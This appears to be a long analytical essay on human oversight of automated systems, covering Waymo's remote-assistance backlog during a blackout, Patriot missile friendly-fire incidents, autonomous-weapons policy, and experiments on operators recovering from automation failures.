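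Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo at first refused to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. The company published the number of stops three weeks later.

### Why an average staffing ratio fails

In an invented example, ten operators each take 20 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 30 a minute. Cars normally send 15 a minute, so the operators are busy half the time. Then the traffic lights go out, and the cars send 60 requests a minute. After ten minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait ten minutes.

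If the surge ends at that point, average demand over the whole day is 15.3 requests a minute, hardly more than usual. A company that based its staffing on the daily average would think it had twice as many people as it needed.

Once demand returns to normal, the operators need 20 minutes to clear the queue. This estimate is optimistic because stopped cars block others, which may then need help too. Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of law and technology, noticed some robotaxis blocking others in pictures of the outage. Operators may have to move particular cars first to clear such a jam, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case.

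Suppose every ten waiting cars cause one extra request per minute. The queue then reaches about 515 after ten minutes instead of 300. When the original surge ends, those cars still cause about 52 requests a minute on top of the usual 15, so the queue keeps growing. The queue clears by itself only if the surge lasts less than about four minutes. If the surge lasts longer, the company has to take cars off the road, find more operators or let the cars decide for themselves. Waymo waited nearly an hour after requests surged before it suspended its service.

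Fan-out can change just as suddenly. If a car needs 20 seconds of help after every 20 minutes of driving, one person can serve 61 cars. If traffic lights go out and each car needs that help after every two minutes of driving, the same person can serve only seven.

The number of dark signals alone doesn't explain the San Francisco queue. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. Even if every crossing had happened in the hour before the suspension and had required a 20-second check, agents would have received about 117 requests a minute. Waymo later said it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, and 70 agents could answer 210 such requests a minute. So the checks probably took much longer than 20 seconds, or far fewer agents were free, or the cars were also sending requests about other things, such as the congestion. Waymo's filing gives neither the number of requests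 nor the time agents took to answer them.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem was an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. That seems mostly right, since the cars did what their designers intended. But the designers had decided that a car should keep waiting for an answer no matter how long the queue got.

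### Whether the cars should have asked

Waymo presents the 7,000 crossings as evidence that its cars can handle dark signals. It does not say how many of those crossings a person confirmed first, so the figure isn't a success rate for automation alone. It also does not say how often an agent told a car not to go. If agents almost always agreed with the car, the checks may have added little except delay.

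Under the basic cost rule, the same check can be sensible on an ordinary evening and harmful during an outage. Suppose a confirmation prevents an average loss of 0.5 per crossing, and each second of waiting adds a loss of 0.01. The car should ask for confirmation if it can expect an answer within 50 seconds. Waymo says answers usually come promptly, so the car should normally ask. With a ten-minute queue, however, the loss from waiting is 6, twelve times the loss that the confirmation prevents.

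Whether a car asks should therefore depend on the current length of the queue, which the company's computers can easily send to every car. This calculation also leaves out the delay that each question causes for the cars behind it in the queue.

A time limit on the wait, like the one for the office assistants, works only if the car has something acceptable to do when the limit expires. It could cross as it would at any four-way stop, or pull over. Stopping is safe only in the right place, and often only for a short time. A car at the kerb can wait much longer than one in the middle of a junction because it does less harm there.

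### One decision for a whole district

Waymo's filing describes two changes since the outage. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now alerts Waymo's staff. Waymo also has a system for marking a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more information so that they send fewer requests. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, said that the cars no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark lights in a regionwide outage.

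People are still involved, but they now decide for a whole district instead of for each junction. In the staffing example, halving the surge from 60 requests a minute to 30 would prevent the queue. Ten extra operators would also prevent it, but the twenty operators would then be idle for three-quarters of a normal day. The decision for the district can also be better, because a single car detects only one dark traffic light, while the company can find out that a third of the city has no power.

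But a mistake now affects many cars at once. During the outage, police officers directed traffic by hand at some junctions, and a car that treated these as ordinary four-way stops could drive against an officer's signals. Marking a district should therefore only stop cars from asking whether the lights are working, and they should still request help with any other problem. The filing includes no test results for either change. An alert designed for dark traffic lights may also miss the next surge if an earthquake or a flood causes it.

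At the hearing, city supervisor Bilal Mahmood questioned Waymo's reliance on agents in the Philippines to assess an emergency in San Francisco. Jain replied that their location had made no difference in the outage. Waymo's published figures support him on connection speed. A message typically takes about 150 milliseconds to reach agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds to reach those abroad, and that difference is trivial compared with a wait of several minutes.

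### Regulation and supervision ratios in 2026

In May 2026, CPUC staff asked Waymo how it protects riders and the public during major disruptions. Waymo described its incident response teams, changes to operations and messages to riders. Staff approved the company's updated passenger safety plan on 14 August in CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), which allows Waymo to expand its driverless service to more of Northern and Southern California.

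San Diego's public transport operator had objected to the expansion, partly because stalled cars could block buses and trams, as they had blocked streets in San Francisco. The staff replied that they could judge only whether the plan met existing requirements, and that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles is responsible for deciding whether the cars can operate safely on public roads. The approval is therefore not a finding about the outage.

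KQED reports that, from July 2026, a California law requires robotaxi companies to have a phone line on which emergency services can reach a person within 30 seconds. A limit on waiting time is a sensible rule because it applies during a surge as well as on a quiet day. But this one covers calls from emergency services, not requests from cars, so a company could comply while its cars waited at junctions for half an hour. Waymo opposes a fixed response time for its separate passenger support line, arguing that staffing and response times will vary as its fleet grows and its cars become able to handle more situations alone.

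Senator Markey's office questioned seven companies about remote assistance and concluded that driverless cars need much stricter safeguards than cars with a backup driver. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey then asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate. Missy Cummings, who helped develop the formula that includes waiting time, also sees the outage as a reason to regulate how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

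Waymo had about 3,000 cars in February 2026, or roughly 43 for each of the 70 agents on duty. Cummings and Mitchell mention earlier simulations in which one person controlled up to 12 aircraft or eight ground vehicles. These figures are not directly comparable, because Waymo's agents answer questions and do not monitor the cars. The 3,000 cars are also unlikely to all be on the road at once, and the 70 agents include a team for collisions and emergencies.

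One agent for every 43 cars may be plenty or far too few, depending on how often the cars request help. If each request takes 20 seconds and agents should be busy no more than 70% of the time, each car can request help about once every 20 minutes. To judge whether staffing is adequate, a regulator would need to know how long cars wait in the worst hour of the year and how quickly the company can add staff. At the March hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when the company would be able to respond faster.

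## Air defence and the value of a person's approval

An air-defence crew that shoots down the wrong aircraft cannot undo it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot system, which tracks objects with radar and fires missiles at apparent threats, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. Human involvement did not prevent either mistake. A crew decided to launch in one case, and an officer's order set off the launch in the other.

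### Two operating modes

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the system fires only after an operator authorises it (management by consent). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (management by exception). Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* how crews came to depend on the automatic mode. He is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked with air-defence systems for more than 35 years.

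Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and objects are harder to identify. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. But intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complicated for a person to control step by step, so crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. According to Hawley, the Army then came to trust this mode far too much.

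Hawley had warned about this in an unpublished paper in 1992, so he is not a neutral judge of what followed. But the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, also found that Patriot's operation in 2003 was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

### The Tornado and a minute to decide

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003. As it began to descend, its flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight towards them. They sent an electronic "friend or foe" request, got no reply and launched. They had about one minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which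 also lists what had gone wrong beforehand:

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the kinds Iraq might have.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the crew did not know about.
- The battery (the Patriot unit) had not loaded the codes for an unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
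- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.
- The crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms.

The missing codes may have made no difference if the power failure had disabled all of this aircraft's identification signals, but the inquiry still counted them as a contributory factor. It also described the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that it was cut off from its headquarters, not that the software fired by itself.

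If the crew had held their fire, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's flight path changed. Waiting was therefore the most useful thing they could have done, but their training discouraged it, and it would have been dangerous if the Tornado had really been a missile.

### The F-18 and an order to get ready

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired. They had the batteries put their launchers on standby while the software stayed in automatic mode, so the system could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready".

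Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the order removed the last obstacle to automatic fire, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F-18. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure.

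Under the standby rule, the officer approved the state of a launcher rather than an attack on a particular target, so the rule only resembled an approval step. A safer control would have separated the orders "get ready" and "fire at this track" so that no one could give the second by giving the first.

### Less involvement, more or better informed

The table gives a judgement of what would probably have happened in each incident under three other arrangements.

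| | No human involvement | Another person's approval | Better information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | Same shot, perhaps sooner | Little help if that person saw only the same symbol | Probably no shot, given a data link to headquarters or narrower criteria |
| F-18 | A shot at the false track, perhaps too early to find the F-18 | Probably no shot, if the person had to approve a named target | Probably no shot, if the officer had known the operating mode |

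The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control. That would have suited the F-18 case, in which nobody had meant to fire. In the Tornado case, the crew had already decided to fire, and they needed better evidence more than another approval step.

In a third incident, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. Fox News reports that the Patriot had mistakenly tracked the aircraft first. Giving people more control over Patriot would not prevent every such error, because this shot came from the aircraft.

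The Board's figures also show how a very accurate system can shoot down friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and with about 60 Patriot units in the area, the units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. In two million observations, a system that mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once in a million times would be expected to do so twice. Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles, so two of its eleven engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft.

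In those eleven engagements, nine of the ten supposed ballistic missiles were real, while the only supposed anti-radiation missile the Board mentions was the Tornado. The sample is tiny, but the two classifications seem to have deserved different levels of trust. A battery could have fired automatically at ballistic missiles and required approval, or at least a delay, for anti-radiation missiles.

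After the F-18 incident, the Air Force went much further and barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each engagement. Hawley says there is often too little time to get permission when a ballistic missile is approaching, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles came, which he attributes to luck. The restriction made another friendly-fire incident less likely, but it also meant that a real missile might get through while a unit was asking for permission.

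### When there is no time to ask

Hawley thinks automatic fire is clearly necessary in a saturation attack, when so many missiles arrive at once that operators cannot deal with them individually.

Suppose 40 missiles arrive within two minutes and an operator needs 10 seconds to approve each shot. The operator can approve 12, and the other 28 missiles get through. If each causes a loss of 10, the total loss is 280. Automatic fire that stopped all 40 would be better even if it were certain to shoot down one friendly aircraft, at a loss of 100.

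On a quiet day, the same battery detects a single apparent missile, with a 20% chance that it is really a friendly aircraft. Automatic fire now has an expected loss of 20. An operator with enough time might refuse three-quarters of the mistaken shots and 5% of the correct ones. That would reduce the expected loss to 5.4, made up of 5 for friendly aircraft and 0.4 for missiles that get through.

So neither mode is always better. A commander could switch the battery to automatic when a large attack begins, which takes one human decision instead of 40. But everyone involved has to know which mode the battery is in, and in the F-18 incident the officer giving the orders apparently did not.

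Conditions in Iraq in 2003 were much closer to the quiet day. There were eleven engagements in 30 days, so crews had few decisions to make, but each crew had to stay alert through long periods when nothing happened and then decide within about a minute. Faster automation does not help much with that unless it is also better at recognising friendly aircraft.

### Arguments against automatic fire

It makes sense for a collision-avoidance system to act on a very small probability of a collision, because a needless climb does little harm. A needless missile launch, however, can kill the crew of a friendly aircraft. If shooting one down is as bad as letting an enemy missile through, the system should fire only when the target is more likely than not to be hostile. Patriot's operators can abort a missile in flight, but only if they realise their mistake within seconds.

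Unfamiliar situations are another reason for caution. Hawley calls Patriot's rules "brittle" because they handle clear cases well but ambiguous ones badly. A person may notice that a supposed missile is following the usual route of returning aircraft, but only with time, experience and a view of the wider airspace. The crew that fired on the Tornado had little of any of these; FlightGlobal describes them as newly trained.

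An enemy may also exploit predictable behaviour. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the 2012 version of the US directive on autonomous weapons listed enemy cyber attacks among the possible causes of failure. The false track in the F-18 incident came from accidental interference. An enemy who could create such tracks deliberately might get a battery to waste its missiles or fire at its own side, and the same trick could work on every battery with the same software. But an enemy can also exploit human approval, by sending more cheap drones than the operators have time to approve shots against. The risk of exploitation therefore doesn't clearly favour either arrangement.

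### The dispute over "appropriate" human judgement

US policy does not require a person to approve every shot. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires that commanders and operators of autonomous weapons be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief notes that the directive permits weapons that select and engage targets under human supervision for urgent defence, for example against saturation attacks.

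This flexibility makes sense, given how much the best arrangement depends on the attack. But Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive doesn't make clear what level is appropriate or who decides. Hawley makes a similar complaint about an older requirement for "positive human control" over air and missile defence. In his experience, officials could consider it met with little more than a "warm body" at the controls.

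The wording may be changing. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security published an analysis arguing for tighter definitions. A Senate committee has endorsed a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the bill would also require systems to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility". That phrase has the same weakness unless somebody defines what the responsible person must know and be able to do.

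Military doctrine seems to be moving towards less human involvement. Bloomberg reviewed unpublished US targeting guidance from April 2026 that foresees AI initiating actions while people monitor it, instead of people initiating them. The guidance also says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. In the same report, which NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both can be true, because the guidance describes future systems and the official was describing current ones. However, a human who is "in the loop" may not be able to change the result.

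### Measuring what the approver contributes

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how much a person contributes to an outcome. They measure how uncertain the outcome remains to someone who knows everything the automation observed, concluded and chose. The person's contribution is zero if this information predicts the outcome perfectly, and total if it doesn't help predict the outcome at all.

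The measure uses entropy, a quantity from information theory. For an event with probability $q$, such as firing at a contact, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

This is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 when both outcomes are equally likely. Let $Z$ be the outcome (fire or hold fire) and $Y$ the automation's classification. For a weapon whose operator makes the final choice, the person's share of causal responsibility is

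$$\text{share} = \frac{H(Z \mid Y)}{H(Z)}$$

The denominator is the uncertainty about the outcome before one knows the classification, and the numerator is what remains afterwards.

Suppose the automation examines 100 contacts, recommends firing at 20 and holds fire on the rest. The operator approves 19 of the 20 and refuses one. For a contact picked at random, the chance of firing is 19%, which gives an entropy of 0.70 bits. Once the recommendation is known, the outcome is certain for 80 contacts. Each of the other 20 has a 95% chance of approval, which gives 0.29 bits, so the average over all 100 is 0.057 bits. The operator's share of the entropy is 0.057/0.70, or about 8%.

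| Recommendations approved | Uncertainty before | Uncertainty after | Operator's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 0.72 | 0 | 0% |
| 19 of 20 | 0.70 | 0.057 | 8% |
| 15 of 20 | 0.61 | 0.16 | 27% |
| 10 of 20 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 43% |

An operator who approves everything has no causal share in the outcome, even if the rules require their signature on every shot. Douer and Meyer analysed an automated weapon and found that the human share was often low even when people had major functions. They conclude that general policies of keeping a human in the loop are misleading.

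### A small share can still be valuable

The measure is seriously limited as a guide to design because it counts influence whether or not it does any good. If one of the 20 recommended targets is a friendly aircraft, an operator who refuses only that target prevents every error but has a share of only 8%. An operator who refuses one target at random has the same share, but 19 times out of 20 the refused target is a real threat and the friendly aircraft is lost anyway.

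An operator who decides by tossing a coin would have a share of 43%. If the weapon fires only with approval, an operator who misses half of the requests while on the telephone would have the same share. Douer and Meyer avoid such cases by assuming that the operator is rational, knows how good the automation is and makes a choice each time. Their model also leaves out time, so it treats approval and veto as equivalent, but they differ when a busy person may not respond.

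A low share of overruled recommendations can even be a good sign, because a sensible operator overrules automation less often as it improves. Telling sensible agreement from approval in name only requires knowing which recommendations the operator refuses. Real engagements are too rare to show this for any one crew, with only eleven in a month across dozens of batteries. An army could instead insert simulated friendly aircraft into exercises, at a realistic workload, and count how many the crew would have shot down. By 2017 the Army had added incidents like those of 2003 to its training, but Hawley reports that similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

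Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that "human in the loop" is often a reassuring label with no evidence behind it. Theirs is a position paper, but it cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies. The review found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance, relative to the better one alone, when the AI was better and improved it when the person was. Wilson and colleagues infer that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. That doesn't follow, because a person working with an excellent AI may do worse than that AI alone but still better than with a mediocre one.

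They also point to a legal incentive for nominal approval. They say that some rights to an explanation under European data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. An organisation that adds a person who approves everything might therefore reduce the protection of the people affected without improving any decision.

### Causal share and blame

Douer and Meyer distinguish causal responsibility from role duties, legal liability and moral responsibility. An operator can have the duty to prevent mistakes and be fully liable for them while having almost no influence on the outcome. The human who serves as a "moral crumple zone" in a self-driving car is in this position.

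The officer in the F-18 incident, by contrast, gave an order that had a decisive effect, but he did not understand what it would do. An Army board judged that he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch, and it recommended a reprimand because he had not. Hawley considers this unfair and a case of hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

Calculating causal share can't settle that disagreement, because the measure is an average over many decisions. Blame for one event depends on what the person knew, what they intended and whether they had a fair chance to act differently. A crew that had time to check and didn't bother can be to blame despite a low share, while a high share isn't enough to blame an officer whose equipment misled him.

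The measure also leaves out some of the people involved. Someone chose the broad criteria that matched the Tornado, but in the formula those criteria count as part of the automation. Someone also sent the battery into action without its communications equipment. Other people can therefore be responsible even when the operator's share is zero. The important human decisions may have happened months earlier, and an investigation that starts with the person at the console could easily miss them.

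### Target lists in Ukraine and drones beside fighters

The Cipher Brief's opinion article applies these questions to two Ukrainian systems. Avengers analyses video and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, which people check before any attack. The article warns that exhausted staff may "rubber-stamp" what they cannot properly review. Octopus, a drone that intercepts Russian drones, is designed to work without approval for each interception. The article argues that requiring approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than supervised automatic fire.

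The argument about Octopus is plausible for the same reason as in the 40-missile example, and a drone that mistakenly hits another drone will usually do less harm than a missile that hits a crewed aircraft. But the article gives no measured comparison of casualties to support the argument.

The value of a person's approval of Avengers' targets depends on how many reviewers there are and what information they see. One person working 40 hours a week would have 12 seconds for each of the 12,000 weekly targets, while 50 people would have ten minutes per target. The number of targets alone therefore doesn't show that approval is worthless. The best evidence would be how many wrong targets the reviewers reject.

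The US Air Force expects a similar problem with Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters from around the end of the decade. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey said in December 2026 that operators already face an overwhelming mental load and that connecting everything risks "drowning people in the data". It adds that past proposals range from three to eight drones per fighter. Cropsey's warning is a senior officer's judgement rather than a measurement, but simple arithmetic supports it. If each drone asks one question a minute and each answer takes eight seconds, three drones take up 40% of the pilot's time. Eight drones would need 64 seconds of answers every minute, leaving no time to fly the aircraft.

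Cropsey wants pilots to have a relatively simple set of decisions. That would save time, for instance if a pilot could approve one plan for a group of drones. But a simple display can also hide how weak the evidence is. The Patriot crew in Kuwait saw a single symbol that meant an anti-radiation missile, and it didn't show that the criteria behind it were too broad. A pilot who has eight seconds to approve an attack needs to see the main reason for doubt next to the recommendation, such as a missing identification signal or a track that only one sensor has detected.

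## What happens when the automation fails

A person who approves or monitors automated decisions usually must also take over if the automation fails. By then they may have done little of the task themselves for hours. *Ironies of Automation* described this problem in industrial plants, and later experiments have tried to measure it. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites laboratory work by Wickens and Kessel, in which operators who no longer controlled a system reacted more slowly and less accurately when they had to respond. A trial in which the automation works properly will not reveal this problem.

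### Air traffic control with less or more automation

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students acted as air traffic controllers in a simulator. They accepted aircraft into their sector, handed them off at the other side and tried to prevent conflicts, in which two aircraft at the same altitude would come within 5 nautical miles of each other. To find a conflict, a student had to predict the future positions of two aircraft on converging paths. The student could then click on both aircraft to make one climb 1,000 feet.

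Half of the students had a lower degree of automation, which highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. Some of these pairs would pass each other safely, so the student still had to judge each one. The other half had a higher degree of automation, which made one aircraft climb without asking and recorded this in a log. The three half-hour sessions included 30 conflicts. Both kinds of automation handled 24 of them correctly and missed the same six, which the students had to find themselves.

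| Measure | Result with the higher degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Time to resolve a missed conflict | 12.1 s longer |
| Share of missed conflicts resolved | No significant difference |
| False reports of conflicts | Fewer |
| Trust in the automation | Higher |
| Workload | Slightly lower, possibly by chance |
| Fatigue | No significant difference |

Students who had left the conflicts to the automation caught about as many of its misses, but later. In 12.1 seconds an aircraft flying at 510 knots covers about 1.7 nautical miles, a third of the required separation.

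Griffiths and colleagues did not measure how well the students with the lower degree of automation handled the 24 routine conflicts, so the experiment shows the loss at failure but only part of the routine gain. As a rough comparison, six recoveries that each take 12.1 seconds longer add up to about 73 seconds over the 90 minutes. The higher degree of automation spared students from resolving 24 conflicts, so it saved more time than it lost if each conflict would have taken more than about 3 seconds. But a delay in recovery is more serious than time spent on a routine conflict, because two aircraft keep converging while nobody acts.

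The automation in this experiment failed in one conflict out of five, so the students had good reason to keep watching. Many real supervisors watch systems that "very rarely fail" (*Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*). A supervisor facing their first failure in months would probably take longer to recover than these students did.

An experiment on simulated combat flying also supports keeping the person involved. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they controlled the weapons and the computer found and identified targets than they did under full automation. The paper recommends that pilots keep the final decision to release weapons, but faster monitoring doesn't show that they would attack fewer wrong targets.

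### Overloaded and tired supervisors

Griffiths and colleagues paused the simulation every three minutes and asked students to rate their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement from 1 to 10. They then checked whether a student's ratings before a failure predicted how well the student handled it.

When a student's workload rating was one point above their own average, the odds that they would resolve a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. A student who normally resolves 80% of missed conflicts would resolve about 70% with one extra point of workload and about 57% with two. One extra point of fatigue reduced the odds by a factor of 1.40. Engagement did not predict recovery when the researchers analysed both groups together.

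Higher trust went with better recovery, which is surprising if trust mainly leads people to stop checking. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that a student's trust may have risen because they had learned to predict what the automation would do. However, an earlier experiment by the same group found that rising trust slowed recovery, especially in people who already trusted the automation more than others did. It also found no effect of workload. Such ratings would therefore be a rather weak basis for an adaptive system to decide who is fit to take over.

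The separate results for the two groups suggest that being more involved may help least when the operator is busiest, but a direct comparison gave no good evidence that workload affected the groups differently. With the lower degree of automation, each extra point of workload slowed recovery by 5.76 seconds, so two points would cancel nearly all of the 12.1-second advantage. Students with the higher degree of automation showed no significant slowing.

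### Monitoring displays with different error rates

Many supervisors watch several automated systems that differ in reliability. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 people monitor displays whose automation was right 70%, 85% or 95% of the time. People failed to detect the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and they detected fewer failures when their workload was high.

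As with RoboLeader, nothing prompts the supervisor to look for anything the automation missed. Finding a miss means redoing the automation's work, which a busy person does not have time to do.

An eye tracker showed that people divided their attention about equally among the three displays. If each display handles 100 cases, the three make 30, 15 and 5 errors, so a person who divides their attention equally spends a third of their time on the display that makes a tenth of the errors. Foroughi and colleagues take this as a sign that people tend to trust or distrust a set of displays as a whole. People also detected failures at about the same rate on all three displays, so they did not make up for the worst one by checking it more carefully.

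People are also slow to learn how reliable a system is. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed three experiments in which 240 students classified ships with automated advice. After each ship the students learned whether the advice had been right, and estimated the chance that the next advice would be right. On average, their estimates moved towards the true reliability but lagged behind it, and the most recent result had a large effect. One of the models that Strickland and colleagues compared describes this learning as

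$$\text{new estimate} = \text{old estimate} + a\,(\text{result} - \text{old estimate})$$

The result is 1 if the advice was right and 0 if it was wrong, and $a$ is how strongly the person reacts to each result. Suppose $a$ is 0.1 and the person believes the automation is 90% reliable. A single error lowers the estimate to 81%, even if the automation is no worse than before. If its true reliability instead drops to 50%, the estimate is still about 64% on average after ten cases. The students at least learned the right answer every time. A supervisor who overlooks a miss may never find out about it, and would then have no reason to lower the estimate.

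A busy supervisor can therefore be a much poorer safeguard than a safety calculation assumes. As with MCAS, a recovery rate measured in calm conditions may greatly overstate how often operators recover in the conditions where the automation actually fails.

### Eighteen experiments on the degree of automation

Researchers call the trade-off between routine gains and losses at failure the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, describes the main evidence for it, a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and others of 18 experiments. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The meta-analysis ranked both the degrees and the results within each experiment, then calculated how well the two rankings matched. A correlation of +1 means a measure rose with every step towards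 more automation, and −1 means it fell with every step.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after a failure | 9 | −0.34 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The gain in routine performance is well supported, but the other effects are weaker and less consistent. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. The evidence that more automation lowers workload is weaker than the meta-analysis reports. It gives a 5.6% probability of a result at least this strong by chance, but its test statistic (t = −1.28 across 12 experiments) corresponds to about 11%.

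The correlations also show only the direction of each effect. A drop in performance from 90% to 80% counts the same as a drop from 90% to 10% if both are statistically significant. The designer's choice depends on whether the loss when the automation fails is larger than the gain during routine operation, and the designer cannot determine this from the meta-analysis.

Its most specific claim is that the trade-off becomes much steeper at the boundary between automation that analyses information and automation that chooses what to do. In six experiments that compared systems across this boundary, the average correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. A plausible explanation is that people who choose the actions themselves have to keep track of what is going on, so they are ready when the automation fails.

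However, only two of these six experiments seem to have measured performance after a failure. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. The boundary is therefore a reasonable hypothesis but not an established one. The air traffic experiment, which tested automation on both sides of the boundary, partly supports it. Students recovered more slowly when the automation acted for them, but not significantly less often.

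### The dispute over realistic control rooms

Most participants in these 18 experiments were students doing fairly simple tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the trade-off in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, where crews of licensed operators carried out procedures with the help of a computer system, at several degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with more automation, contrary to the lumberjack effect, and they did not find the expected effects on workload or on performance after a failure. They advise caution in applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

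Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test, for several reasons:

- The failure was a valve that did not close, while the computer system that helped the crews kept working.
- With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment could have missed a real difference.
- The researchers did not measure routine performance, so they could not compare it with performance after a failure.
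- The awareness questions covered which plant readings were important, not what the readings were at that moment.
- The operators' own ratings suggested that they felt more out of touch when the system did more.

The point about the valve matters because a system that helps crews manage faults, and does not fail itself, could easily be more useful when it does more. The experiment shows little about how a crew would cope if the system suddenly gave a wrong instruction.

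But a designer has to prepare for both situations, and both may count as "automation failure". *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that definitions of the term can be too narrow as well as too broad, and reviews three aviation incidents that do not fit the narrow definition. MCAS is hard to classify because its software responded as designed to a false sensor reading.

The small number of crews is a more serious weakness. Failing to find an effect with eight crews does not show that it is absent or too small to matter. Jamieson and Skraaning nevertheless kept their sceptical conclusion in a further response, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). They had already questioned whether levels of automation are useful to designers at all, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*.

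Wickens and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the effect applies to real work, and that seems right. Experienced crews may keep watching the plant in a way that students do not. They may also lose manual skills over years, which no experiment lasting a few hours can measure. A designer should therefore test recovery with the people who will use the system, and include cases where the automation itself is wrong.

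### Routine gains against failure losses

A test that measures performance both in normal operation and after failures makes it possible to compare two designs. Let $f$ be the share of cases in which the automation fails. Let $g$ be the average advantage of the more automated design when the automation works, and $\ell$ its average disadvantage when the automation fails. The more automated design is better overall if

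$$(1-f)\,g > f\,\ell \qquad \text{or} \qquad f < \frac{g}{g+\ell}$$

This invented example compares two systems for preventing aircraft conflicts. When the automation works, the average loss per conflict is 1 with the more automated system and 3 with the less automated one, which takes up more of the controller's time. When the automation fails, controllers leave 20% of conflicts unresolved with the more automated system and 10% with the other. Each unresolved conflict counts as a loss of 1,000, so the average losses are 200 and 100. This gives $g = 3 - 1 = 2$ and $\ell = 200 - 100 = 100$.

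| Share of cases in which the automation fails | Average cost, more automated | Average cost, less automated |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40.8 | 22.4 |
| 5% | 11.0 | 7.9 |
| 2% | 4.98 | 4.94 |
| 1% | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.1% | 1.2 | 3.1 |

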